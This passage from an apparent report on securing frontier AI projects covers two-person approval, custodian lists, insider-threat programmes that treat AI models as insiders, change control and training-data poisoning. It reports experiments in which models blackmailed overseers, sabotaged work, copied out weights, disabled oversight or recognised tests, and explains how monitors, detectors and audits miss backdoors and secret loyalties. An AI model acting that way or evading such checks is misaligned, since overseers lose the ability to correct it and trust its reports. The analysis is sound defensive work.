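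When one copy of an AI model fails, the chance that a second copy also fails is close to 100%. Both have the same weights, so they share any backdoor, and an argument that fools one will probably fool the other. If each copy fails 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is still near 1%, so the second copy adds almost no protection. It may catch a random error, since copies of a model do not always give the same answer, but it is little use against a planted flaw or a goal that both copies share. Copies may also help each other, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

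Thiergart and colleagues do not extend their two-manufacturer rule for encryption devices to AI approvers, but the same reasoning applies. Models from two developers would share fewer faults than two copies of one model, though their faults may not be fully independent because developers train on much of the same text.

Pairing a person with a model is better still, if the person pays attention. An engineer who receives hundreds of requests a day from AI agents will start approving them unread. If the second approver accepts half of all requests without reading them, a compromised first approver succeeds about half the time. The chance of failure then rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%, so adding the second approver only halves the risk.

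These figures also describe one particular pair. A company with many custodians has many possible pairs, and an attacker needs only one of them.

| Custodians, each with a 1% chance of compromise | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

If each custodian has a 1% chance of being a traitor or having their login stolen, a company with 100 custodians should expect one such case and has a one in four chance of two or more. Cutting the list to ten makes the chance of two or more about sixty times smaller. The 1% is an assumption, and it is probably too low for staff whom a powerful state has made its top priority, but a shorter list is safer at any plausible figure.

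Two compromised custodians can use their position only if they can approve each other's requests. The NIST catalogue on which the SL5 draft builds suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder, and a company could go further by having a computer pick the second approver at random. In a group of 100, a custodian with one accomplice would then have about a 1% chance of drawing that person on any request. After about 70 requests, however, the custodian would have a roughly 50% chance of drawing the accomplice at least once, so random selection works only if an honest approver's refusal triggers an inquiry.

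The NIST catalogue also cautions against two-person approval where an emergency needs an immediate response. A company could require two people to start a model or change its weights, but only one to stop it.

### What strict access costs safety research

Strict limits on access to model weights may slow safety research more than the capabilities research that makes models dangerous. Much of the most promising safety research consists of experiments on the newest models, because no theory yet reliably predicts how an advanced model will behave. Researchers test methods of safety training and look for ways past their own monitors. Weaker models are poor substitutes because they may lack the abilities that make the newest ones dangerous. Capabilities research also needs the weights, but researchers can test many of its ideas on small models first.

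Waiting for approval is the most obvious delay. In a hypothetical case where a researcher runs 20 short experiments in an eight-hour day, each suggested by the result of the last, a two-hour wait before each one would cut the number to four at most. A lot of research proceeds in small steps like these, and a ban on interactive coding slows that research the most. Security software adds further delays when it flags normal work as an attack and locks a researcher out.

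Limits on outgoing data create a different problem, especially for interpretability research. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and the internal activity of each layer is recorded as 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, or 2 megabytes per token across all layers. At the illustrative cap of 100 kilobytes a second, the activity for one token would take 20 seconds to leave the enclave. For a transcript of 100,000 tokens, the activity would take 23 days to leave, while the text would take 4 seconds.

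Interpretability researchers therefore could not move their analysis to the wider network, where they could write code more freely. Even small exports might need review, because data about a model's internals may reveal something about its weights.

Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Researchers could not freely use the newest model as an assistant, because the company would not yet trust it. They could discuss their work with fewer colleagues and would see fewer results from other teams. People who joined the company because it moved fast might leave.

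The SL5 draft would reduce some of this slowdown. It lets programs in the wider network send questions to a model in an enclave and receive answers, so researchers who only need to test a model's behaviour can do so without touching its weights. Less dangerous models can run outside the enclaves. Most of the slowdown would then affect interpretability research and experiments that retrain the newest model. Monitoring research would also suffer if the company stripped out the chain of thought.

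Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the slowdown. The 10% figure in Situational Awareness is hypothetical. The Palisade talk's 2024 guess that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget concerns money, not time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect securing weights to conflict with productivity less than securing research methods does, since a company can keep weights in one place, but they don't measure the trade-offs. A company could measure the slowdown fairly easily by logging how long its researchers wait and timing the same experiments inside and outside an enclave.

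Restricting access to model weights would probably be worthwhile even if it slowed safety research considerably. If a company leaves its weights exposed to keep its safety researchers productive, a thief can take the model and ignore everything they learn. Situational Awareness similarly argues that a country competing with others does better to move at 90% speed and keep its secrets than to move at full speed and lose them all. But that comparison assumes a small delay and near-certain theft. If interpretability work fell to a fifth of its former pace just as models became dangerous, the lost research might matter more than a moderate reduction in the risk of theft.

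Companies can reduce the delays to safety research without loosening the rules. They could approve a standard set of research tools for use inside enclaves, so that only unusual experiments have to wait, and make some safety researchers custodians. They could also put safety experiments first in the queue, as OpenAI did after the July 2026 incident.

Competition makes it harder to restrict access, because a company that does so alone is slowed down while its rivals are not. Nevo gives this as one reason why market forces won't produce enough security. Competition also weakens the case for strict access as a way to protect a lead, since a faster rival can overtake the company without stealing anything.

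### Fewer people who could refuse

Access limits work much better against a rogue engineer or a spy than against the people who set them. A company's executives choose the custodians, decide which operations need two signatures and can dismiss someone who refuses to sign. If both approvers answer to the same executive, one order from that executive can compromise both. The second approver then adds very little protection, as when both approvers are copies of one AI model.

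A short access list reduces the risk from spies, but it also makes it less likely that someone will refuse an improper order. Suppose that a chief executive wants staff to remove a model's safety training for an improper purpose, and that each person whose help is needed independently has a 20% chance of refusing. If the job takes two people, the chance that at least one refuses is 36%. If it takes ten, the chance is 89%. The real chances are likely to be lower, because an executive who expects to give such an order can give access to people who will obey.

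Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers an extreme case, a single project to build human-level AI under the direct control of the US government. Her report, which draws on interviews with experts, lists misuse of an internal model by its own developers among the dangers. She proposes:

- a channel for technical staff to raise safety concerns, in which a representative speaks for the objector to keep them anonymous, and which has to resolve the concern as well as record it;
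- legal protection for whistleblowers who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely;
- a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models or the granting of wider permissions to existing ones;
- emergency pauses that staff as well as leaders can trigger, and a plan for an attempted power grab from within.

No AI project has tested these proposals together. The board would need an act of Congress, so a private company could not set one up on its own. The proposals still address the right weakness, because each gives somebody outside the chain of command a way to object or intervene.

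Some security measures work against AI safety. Situational Awareness and the Palisade talk both conclude that security against the most capable states will require the government's help. Situational Awareness calls for the power to threaten people who leak secrets with prison, and expects staff to have much less freedom to leave. Under the SL5 draft, custodians accept restrictions on what they do after they quit. Such rules may deter spies, but they also make it riskier for an honest custodian to resign in protest or report a crime. The Palisade talk acknowledges part of this problem. It warns against giving a government exclusive control of such a powerful technology and calls for ways to hold that government to account, but does not specify any.

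A company can limit access to model weights to a few people and still let others see how the weights are used. For example, its board, safety staff and an internal auditor could read a log of who loaded, copied or altered a model, and who approved it, while only ten people could act on the weights. The log would reveal nothing about the weights themselves. Executives would have to be unable to edit it, and its readers would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a suspicious entry.

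A company could let outsiders refuse to unlock the weights as well, by giving a key share to someone its executives cannot dismiss, such as a member of an independent safety committee. The scheme would always have to require the outsider's share, because under the ordinary scheme, in which any two of three shares unlock the weights, two insiders could leave the outsider out. A deputy would need a spare copy of that share in case the outsider fell ill.

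## Insider-threat programmes for staff and for AI models

Two-person approval and a short list of custodians both depend on most of the people involved being honest. An insider-threat programme tries to make sure they are, and to notice early when one is not. It covers employees whom a foreign service has recruited or coerced, employees with a grudge, and careless employees. Some security researchers want the programme to cover AI models too, because a model has access it could misuse.

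### How a programme for staff works

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues base the programme on sorting a company's posts into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to the custodians at level 5. The company reviews each post's level every year. The level determines how thoroughly the company checks the person in the post and what that person has to accept in return.

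| Level | Background check | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Detailed disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| 3 | Detailed disclosure form | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and with referees | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval |
| 5 | Form, plus interviews with the person and with referees | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

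The form is modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for background investigations. The company repeats the check every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. It also does so when someone moves to a more sensitive post or when monitoring finds something worrying.

Monitoring also increases with the level. At levels 1 and 2 it consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. Custodians work under close observation whenever they use the most restricted systems.

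Technical monitoring alone is hard to interpret. A large download at three in the morning might be theft, or an engineer working to a deadline. Human resources may know that the same engineer has just fallen out badly with a manager. According to the NIST catalogue behind the draft, lasting disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. Under the draft, the programme therefore includes information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and legal staff, and can suspend a person's access when warning signs appear. Legal staff are included partly because searching personnel records raises privacy problems.

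Most people an insider-threat programme flags will be innocent. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and in a year its monitoring flags 90% of spies and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 22 people, of whom 20 are honest. A flag can justify a temporary suspension and an inquiry, but not much more. If colleagues treat suspension as a disgrace, managers will put it off until they are certain, which may be too late. A programme that counts complaints as a sign of disgruntlement can also deter people from reporting dangers.

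The main benefit for AI safety is that the programme monitors the people who could strip a model's safeguards or spoil a safety test. It also catches mistakes, since an audit for a spy's extra permissions will also find an engineer who kept administrator rights from an old job and could delete a dataset by accident.

An insider-threat programme is also one of the few defences for research methods, which a cap on outbound data does not protect. RAND notes that these methods can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so a company has to worry about far more people than those with access to the weights.

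### What a private company cannot check

Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the strongest private imitation of government clearance that is feasible, and still call private vetting "inherently limited". The government's process shows what is missing. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants, set out up to six steps:

1. A conditional job offer and, where needed, sponsorship for a clearance.
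2. A questionnaire and sometimes fingerprints.
3. A first screening, which includes federal financial and law-enforcement databases.
4. An investigation, in which an investigator may interview the applicant and people who know them.
5. A decision by a trained official under common guidelines.
6. Continuous vetting for as long as the person stays in the job.

Continuous vetting replaces a system that reinvestigated people every five to ten years. Automated checks now cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to each agency.

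A private company can copy these steps, but it lacks the government records they rely on. It can ask an applicant about foreign travel, for example, but it can't check the answer against a government database. A foreign intelligence service that prepares someone for a job at an AI company will make sure their public record looks clean, so the company's check works least well against the attackers it is most worried about.

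State law limits the check further. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer in California, where most leading developers have their headquarters, must tell a candidate about an outside investigator's report and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it concerns. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much staff monitoring California and Illinois law allows.

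A US national security memorandum of June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would get round both the missing records and the disclosure rule. But the company would be acting on advice it can't examine, and the government would have a say in who works on the most powerful models.

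A rule based on nationality would be much simpler to apply, but it would restrict the wrong people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, so any foreign employee testing those models for safety problems would have had to stop for more than two weeks.

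The Just Security proposal would match the depth of vetting to a person's access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and official watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would face a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest scrutiny. Many safety researchers would be in the more heavily vetted groups, so a backlog of checks would delay safety testing sooner than ordinary engineering. The SL5 draft allows provisional access under extra controls during vetting, which could shorten the wait.

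Government vetting fails too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists well-known insiders and the access they held. It is a memo from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, shared counterintelligence with a hostile state and escaped detection for decades. Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency. Terry Childs, San Francisco's chief network engineer, refused to give up control of parts of the city's network, which is closer to sabotage than to spying. Government help would make it harder to plant a spy in an AI company, but the company would still need access limits to contain any spy who got through.

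### The argument that a model is an insider

Pistillo and colleagues use their list of human insiders to argue that an AI model can also be an insider risk. They reduce insider risk to two elements, and a model can meet both. It can have authorised access to something valuable, and it can take actions that could do serious damage, whether on purpose or not.

Their evidence for the first is that AI models now run on classified American military networks, and that the US military's platform for general AI use has had more than 1.3 million users. For the second, they cite experiments in which models leaked information, blackmailed the people in charge of them, sabotaged work or tried to copy out their own weights. In other experiments, models secretly obtained tools they were not supposed to have or tried to disable oversight. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in a test designed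 to provoke it does not show how a model will act in real use.

They also find that American rules on insider risk mostly refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes built on those rules may not cover models at all. They want the government to extend its programmes in three ways:

- test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work;
- monitor it continuously in service, and report and promptly block harmful actions;
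- keep strengthening the controls that limit the damage from a model that has got past both testing and monitoring.

They would also have the government define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and set out how to contain the model, revoke its permissions and review the case. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, the web version of the memo, also recommends evaluating models before deployment.

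The memo concerns government agencies and their contractors, but the argument is stronger for the companies that build the models. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a model used inside such a company often has access to training systems, safety tests, security controls and model weights. A model with that access could interfere with the training of its successor.

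Martin and Mercer (2025) reach a similar view in *I'm Sorry Dave*, starting from personnel security. Martin used to head the British government body that advises on personnel security, and Mercer is an AI researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

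They recommend that personnel security specialists and AI experts work together, and that researchers develop better tests of a model's alignment and its resistance to subversion. The tests should be kept private so that attackers can't prepare a model to pass them. They also suggest having models from different vendors check each other's output, and urge extreme caution before deploying fully autonomous systems.

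Martin and Mercer acknowledge that little has been tested. Personnel security relies heavily on custom, and they call the evidence on both human and AI insiders "flimsy". Pistillo and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they call the two kinds of insider "functionally indistinguishable". A model can do what a spy does, which is a good reason to include it in the programme, but the same measures may not work on it.

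### Controls that work on both

*Risk Reporting* recommends judging human and AI insiders by their means, motive and opportunity. This division helps to explain which measures for staff also work for AI models. Measures that limit opportunity work on any insider with access, but those that act on motive depend on human nature.

The basic limit on opportunity is least privilege, the rule that nobody gets more access than the job requires. People tend to collect access as they change roles, because nobody cancels their old permissions. Martin and Mercer expect AI systems to collect access too, and add that a model might persuade an administrator to give it more access by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise.

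A company can be much stricter with a model than with a person. It can issue permissions for a single task and cancel them an hour later, which human staff would find intolerable. It can also start the model on the next task with no memory of the last one, whereas an engineer who changes teams keeps what they learned. But companies have a commercial incentive to give models wide access from the start, because they use models to process far more information than people can.

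Activity logs also work for AI models, and a company can record everything a model reads and writes without invading anyone's privacy. Just Security recommends logging inputs and outputs to monitor staff, because an employee can get a model to produce sensitive information that was never in a file. A record of who opened which document would miss this. The same log shows what an employee asked for and what the model did, so the company needs to build only one.

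Someone has to read the log, though. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff will get 1,000 false alarms a day. *Risk Reporting* asks companies to state both how often their monitors raise false alarms and what share of known bad behaviour they catch. A monitor could achieve a high catch rate just by flagging almost everything.

The chain of thought is the most informative part of the log, but it is easy to spoil. If developers penalise a model in training for what its reasoning contains, the model may learn to omit misbehaviour from its reasoning instead of stopping it. In a staff programme, this would be like teaching employees which remarks the monitors listen for. *Risk Reporting* cites at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally penalised reasoning in this way, affecting three of its models. For one of them,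 Mythos Preview, the company said it was uncertain how much the incident had changed the model's reasoning in general.

Suspending access is technically easier with a model than with an employee, who has legal rights and may have taken documents home. OpenAI suspended the main model's access in the July 2026 incident. Suspension is hard because work is lost, and the loss grows as a company replaces staff with models. That is a strong argument for the advice of Pistillo and colleagues to settle the grounds for disqualification before anyone has a deadline that depends on the model.

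### Motive and the limits of vetting a model

Martin and Mercer find that none of the usual items in a background check applies directly to an AI model, which has no criminal record, debts, suspicious travel or dubious associates. They suggest that the document a developer publishes about a model's purpose and test results could serve as its CV, and that its training data is the closest equivalent to a person's associates. They also suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could one day keep a record of misconduct by AI systems.

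For AI models, the substitutes for a background check are weaker than the check itself. A background check is valuable because it draws on people with no stake in the outcome, and on years when the applicant had no idea anyone would ask. A developer writes its own account of its model, and a new model has no past to investigate. However, a developer can question its model as often as it likes, which an employer cannot do with staff. Martin and Mercer estimate that, with enough resources, testers might evaluate a model in a day, while a sound judgement of a person takes far longer.

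Pay is another part of personnel security that does not transfer to AI models. A company can pay its custodians well and help those in debt, which makes them harder for a foreign service to bribe. Nobody can bribe a model, so a foreign service would instead try to subvert it through what it reads, with instructions hidden in a document or with poisoned training data. Checks on foreign contacts and finances would miss such an attack because it involves no secret meetings or unexplained money, so a company has to look for it in the model's inputs.

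Loyalty also fails as a safeguard for AI models, for a related reason. Employees who believe in their work, or are attached to their colleagues, may resist an approach and report it. Martin and Mercer cite research showing that nearly all mainstream models tend to flatter and please their users, and that training a model to follow instructions can make it easier to manipulate. An attacker who finds a way to give a model instructions can exploit the same obedience that makes it useful to an employer.

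Fear of prosecution has no obvious counterpart in AI models. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the equivalent of a disciplinary sanction, but a penalty deters only something that wants to avoid it. A model that wanted to avoid decommissioning would also have a reason to hide its mistakes, so the threat could make it harder to oversee. Martin and Mercer think that today's models are unlikely to turn hostile over being switched off, because they are not self-aware. The experiments cited by Pistillo and colleagues make this less reassuring, since a model can blackmail people or copy itself without being self-aware. Martin and Mercer also make a sounder suggestion, which is to deter outsiders from subverting a model by convincing them that the company would detect and expose the attempt.

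Testing before deployment is therefore the main replacement for vetting, but it has a serious weakness: a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that this ability, called evaluation awareness, can undermine security assessments. Job applicants also behave well when they know they are being assessed, which is why the government checks the finances and travel of those it hires for years afterwards.

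The size of the problem depends on whether a model's chances of recognising different tests are independent. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that its new model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would give itself away in any test it did not recognise. If such a model had an independent 80% chance of recognising each test, passing ten tests would reduce the company's estimate to about 1%. But if there was an 80% chance that it could recognise every test the company knows how to build, the same ten passes would reduce the estimate only to about 8%, and another thousand tests of the same kind would not reduce it further.

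The opposite mistake, in which a model takes the real world for a test, is also dangerous, as Anthropic's 2026 incidents showed. Training or testing models in many artificial environments might make this mistake more likely.

There are partial remedies for models that behave well only when they recognise a test. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to a model's internals, which may show signs of deception even if the model behaves perfectly. A company can also build tests from real tasks in its own logs, or place a tempting opportunity to misbehave in routine work, so that the model is less likely to recognise the test.

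Another approach, the control evaluation, avoids the question of motive. Testers instruct a model to get past the company's safeguards and measure how often it succeeds. If the model really tries and fails, it is less worrying whatever its goals. *Risk Reporting* describes Anthropic deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its monitoring catches them. This is like a security team having its own actors pose as spies, and companies can run such exercises for human insiders and AI models together.

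*Risk Reporting* predicts that arguments about a model's motives will matter most in the long run, because a capable model built into every important system will have both the means and the opportunity to do harm. On that view, personnel security is most useful now, while access controls can still contain a model, and will become less useful as models improve.

### When the whole workforce is one insider

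Insider programmes assume that traitors are rare and that most of their colleagues are honest. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the company should expect about ten traitors and will almost never have more than 25. If the company instead runs 1,000 copies of one model that has a 1% chance of being misaligned, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no copies are misaligned and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

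Copies of an AI model share the same weights, which undermines methods that compare individuals. Software that looks for unusual behaviour learns what is normal from everybody's activity, so it won't flag something that every copy does. Reports by colleagues, one of the better sources on human insiders, are also less useful when the colleague has the same weights as the suspect. Suspending one suspect copy doesn't help much if all of them have the fault, and suspending all of them stops the work.

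The copies do not always behave alike, because each sees different instructions and events. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents took part and others declined. A fault that appears only in some circumstances may show up in a few copies first. Investigators can also apply what they learn from one copy to the rest, which they cannot do with people. If one copy sabotages an experiment, the company can reproduce the situation hundreds of times, measure how often the model does it, and withdraw every copy before most have had the chance to do the same.

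A hardened project will struggle to adopt the natural solution, Martin and Mercer's proposal that models from different vendors check each other. Rival developers are unlikely to hand over their best weights to run inside another organisation's air gap, and the project would have to consider whether a rival had hidden anything in them. It could use an open-weight model, but that may be too weak to understand what it is checking. It could also use an older model of its own, but that probably learned from much of the same data as the model being checked. Human reviewers remain the most independent check, so it makes sense to reserve their time for the actions that would do the most damage.

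### What companies and governments require of models

The clearest official rule is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to *Risk Reporting*, the code requires companies that sign it to guard against insiders, expressly including models that sabotage work or copy themselves out. It therefore covers staff and models together, as Pistillo and colleagues would like. The code binds only its signatories, but other companies must still show that they comply with the underlying law.

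California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two American state laws with nearly identical texts, require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight. Developers must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law sets a minimum standard, so a company with weak controls can comply by describing them accurately and following its plan.

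At the federal level, the June 2026 memorandum offers help with vetting people, and the insider rules that Pistillo and colleagues examined were also written for people. The SL5 draft counts misaligned models as insiders but grades only the positions that people hold.

The companies' frameworks have gone further on models than on staff. OpenAI's requires safeguards to withstand both malicious insiders and misaligned models, and Google DeepMind's describes extra measures for internal uses in which a model could undermine human control. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview, it spent 24 hours on a review that included checking whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 acknowledged that its ASL-3 security standard did not cover sophisticated human insiders, because defending against them would take more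 investment than the company had yet made. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present course, companies will automate AI research before they reach SL5.

Outsiders will find it hard to check progress on insider-threat programmes for staff. *Risk Reporting* advises companies to describe these programmes to regulators in a confidential annex, since a published account would help a spy. It suggests including how many people have each level of access and how many can use versions of a model with reduced safety filters. It also asks companies to report whether their models can widen their own access and how much of the models' code goes into service without human review. It considers most of this information about models suitable for a public summary.

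A company could close the gap in the SL5 draft by grading a model's job as it grades an employee's. A model that can change training code would then get the same level as an engineer with that permission, and the company would have to retest it whenever its duties changed. Retraining should count as a change of duties. Martin and Mercer point out that a system already in service may get less scrutiny at an upgrade than before its first deployment, even though new training data can alter its behaviour.

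## Controlling changes to code, data and training runs

Change control checks the changes that people and models make to a project's systems, whereas an insider-threat programme checks the people and models themselves. Every change to code, data or settings needs a review, a test and a recorded approval. Suppose a one-line edit to the program that filters training data lets harmful text through. The edit could have come from a spy, a misaligned model doing routine maintenance, or an engineer who mistyped a number. A reviewer who sees the filter fail its tests can reject the change without knowing who made it or why.

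### Screening incoming data

Before outside data enters an SL5 network, automated detectors scan it in a staging area for content designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues apply these scans to anything a model might read, including images, audio, code and configuration files. Data that a detector flags or can't process stays in quarantine for a person to review, though a company with too much flagged material may review only a sample.

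Most companies would need that exception. If a company screens 100 trillion tokens and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it quarantines a trillion tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 25,000 working years to read them. A less sensitive detector would leave less to read but miss more attacks.

Reliable detection is an unsolved research problem, so the draft also includes measures for attacks that the detector misses. The company keeps samples of the attacks it catches and records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can screen old data again when the detector improves. Anthropic thinks defenders have some advantage because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

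*AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), warns that an attacker could also target the detector itself, by replacing it with a worse one or corrupting the data used to develop it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest canary testing, in which the company plants known harmful samples and checks that the detector catches them. The same test exposes a detector that an engineer has broken by accident or a model has quietly weakened. They also suggest dividing the filtering work among teams so that few insiders understand all of it. They admit that this may produce worse filters, and that it concentrates power in those who understand the whole system.

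Data that a company makes itself never passes through the staging area. Companies increasingly train on text written by their own models, and a compromised model could pass its faults to its successor this way. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of an expert workshop, lists this among the ways AI agents could sabotage safety. Reading the text may not reveal the problem. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated text, provided both come from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to record which model wrote each sample, and to be especially careful with data from the model they are training.

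### Testing and signing code

Code that runs beside the weights needs a cryptographic signature. To sign a program, a company runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and combines the fingerprint with a secret key. A chip that holds the matching public key can confirm that the company approved that exact file. If anyone changes a single character, the fingerprint no longer matches and the chip will not run the program.

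In the SL5 draft, AI chips make this check themselves, down to the small routines that make up a training program, so an attacker who controls the host computer can't run other code on them. A chip can also use attestation to prove to a remote machine which firmware and code it is running.

The signature check stops a saboteur from substituting a program. It also stops a model from running code it has just written beside the weights, and an engineer from launching last week's experimental version by mistake. But it confirms only that somebody approved the code, so the chips will still run a planted bug that the reviewer missed. The same can happen with an urgent fix that skips review.

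Attackers may also target the systems that administer the machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of gaps in existing standards, warns that a breach of the systems that update firmware and assign work could spread across a whole training cluster. It advises companies to treat these systems as their most sensitive network.

### More code than people can read

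Change control is weakest outside the weight enclaves, where the SL5 draft does not require full human review. None of these sources measures how far review lags behind AI-written code, but the amount of that code is growing quickly. Banerjee and Aarne cite the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who said that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025.

If a company's agents write a million lines of code a day and its 100 reviewers can each read 1,000 of them carefully, people can read a tenth of the code. If they choose what to read at random, they have a 10% chance of reading any single planted change. If the sabotage needs ten separate changes, there is a 65% chance that a person reads at least one, though the reader may still not recognise it. Random checks are better at catching sabotage that needs many changes than sabotage that needs only one. The company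 can improve its odds by having people read every change to training code, data filters, monitors and safety tests, and leaving most disposable experiments unread.

Some of those experiments matter as much as the permanent code. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents could falsify the results of safety experiments or insert bugs that delay them. Staff would see only a chart or a number, and an accidental bug could produce the same wrong result. Clymer and colleagues recommend that people still thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models by the time agents do most of the work. They set that threshold at the point where a company would lose more by giving up its agents than by dismissing half of its software researchers and engineers. They also say developers should not rely on AI to judge evidence about safety without a compelling reason to trust it.

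AI reviewers are the obvious way to check so much code, and they are well suited to finding ordinary bugs, which nobody has tried to hide. They are less dependable at catching flaws that a model or a saboteur has hidden. A reviewer with the same weights as the model that wrote the code probably shares its faults, and Thiergart and colleagues note that outside code may contain material designed to manipulate an AI reviewer.

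### Records that reveal tampering

A hardened project also logs who made each change, who approved it and what the tests found. The SL5 draft requires tamper-evident logs for its checks on the chips. One common design stores each entry's fingerprint in the next entry. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, so a forger would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. Anyone else who holds a copy of the latest fingerprint from before the forgery could still detect it.

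A typical fingerprint of the log is 32 bytes. A company could send one out every minute without coming near its outbound data cap, and the fingerprints would reveal nothing about the log's contents. If the recipient is outside the company, the company's executives can't secretly rewrite the log either.

Fingerprints also protect data and finished models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping datasets on storage that nobody can overwrite, with copies in several places, and recalculating the fingerprints from time to time. A mismatch could come from a spy's edit or a failing disk, and the company needs to know about both. Comparing a model in service with the version the company approved guards against a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. It would also reveal that an engineer had loaded the wrong version by mistake.

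### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Fingerprints can't reveal a fault that was in the data from the start. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish attacks that make a model worse from attacks that make it serve the attacker. A worse model will usually score lower on ordinary performance tests. They divide attacks of the second kind by sophistication:

- **Ideological bias** affects answers across the board, so testers can find it by asking many questions on sensitive subjects.
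- **A backdoor** stays hidden until its trigger appears, so testers who don't know the trigger will probably miss it.
- **A secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person, company or state. It needs no trigger, and a capable model would look for ways to advance those interests while concealing them.

Banerjee and Aarne think models cannot yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but may soon be able to. They add that the same poisoning technique might produce a backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. A method that creates a crude backdoor today could therefore do far more harm in a later model.

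To show the scale of the danger, they imagine Chinese operatives in 2028 poisoning a coding agent so that it adds exploitable flaws only to American software. By the time the company discovers this nine months later, the agent has written so much code that nobody can tell which systems are safe. They also report a real, much smaller case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it how users could get round its safety rules.

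They consider states the most likely attackers, but pay particular attention to executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A chief executive could have a model trained to be loyal to him personally, and his own staff would run the change control meant to prevent it.

Banerjee and Aarne propose four lines of defence, and call all of them underdeveloped.

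| Line of defence | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Limits access, logs changes and protects data, weights and filters | Slows work, so companies resist it |
| Data auditing | Screens training data and records where it came from | Misses well-disguised poison |
| Model auditing | Tests the model's behaviour and examines its internal workings | Costs a lot on a huge model, and attackers can design around it |
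| AI control | Monitors and restricts a model that may be compromised | Least developed of the four |

Two recent results expose weaknesses in data auditing in particular. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In experiments on inductive backdoors, the model inferred both the trigger and the harmful behaviour from training data that contained neither, so a filter that looks for suspicious text would find nothing.

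Banerjee and Aarne think an audit that tests only a model's behaviour is unlikely to uncover a backdoor, and say that examining the model's internal activity often finds what those tests miss. A company can use AI control without establishing whether the model has a backdoor. AI control involves monitoring the model live, restricting it to narrow tasks, isolating it and reading its chain of thought, all of which a project needs anyway for a model that may have become misaligned without sabotage.

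### How many poisoned documents it takes

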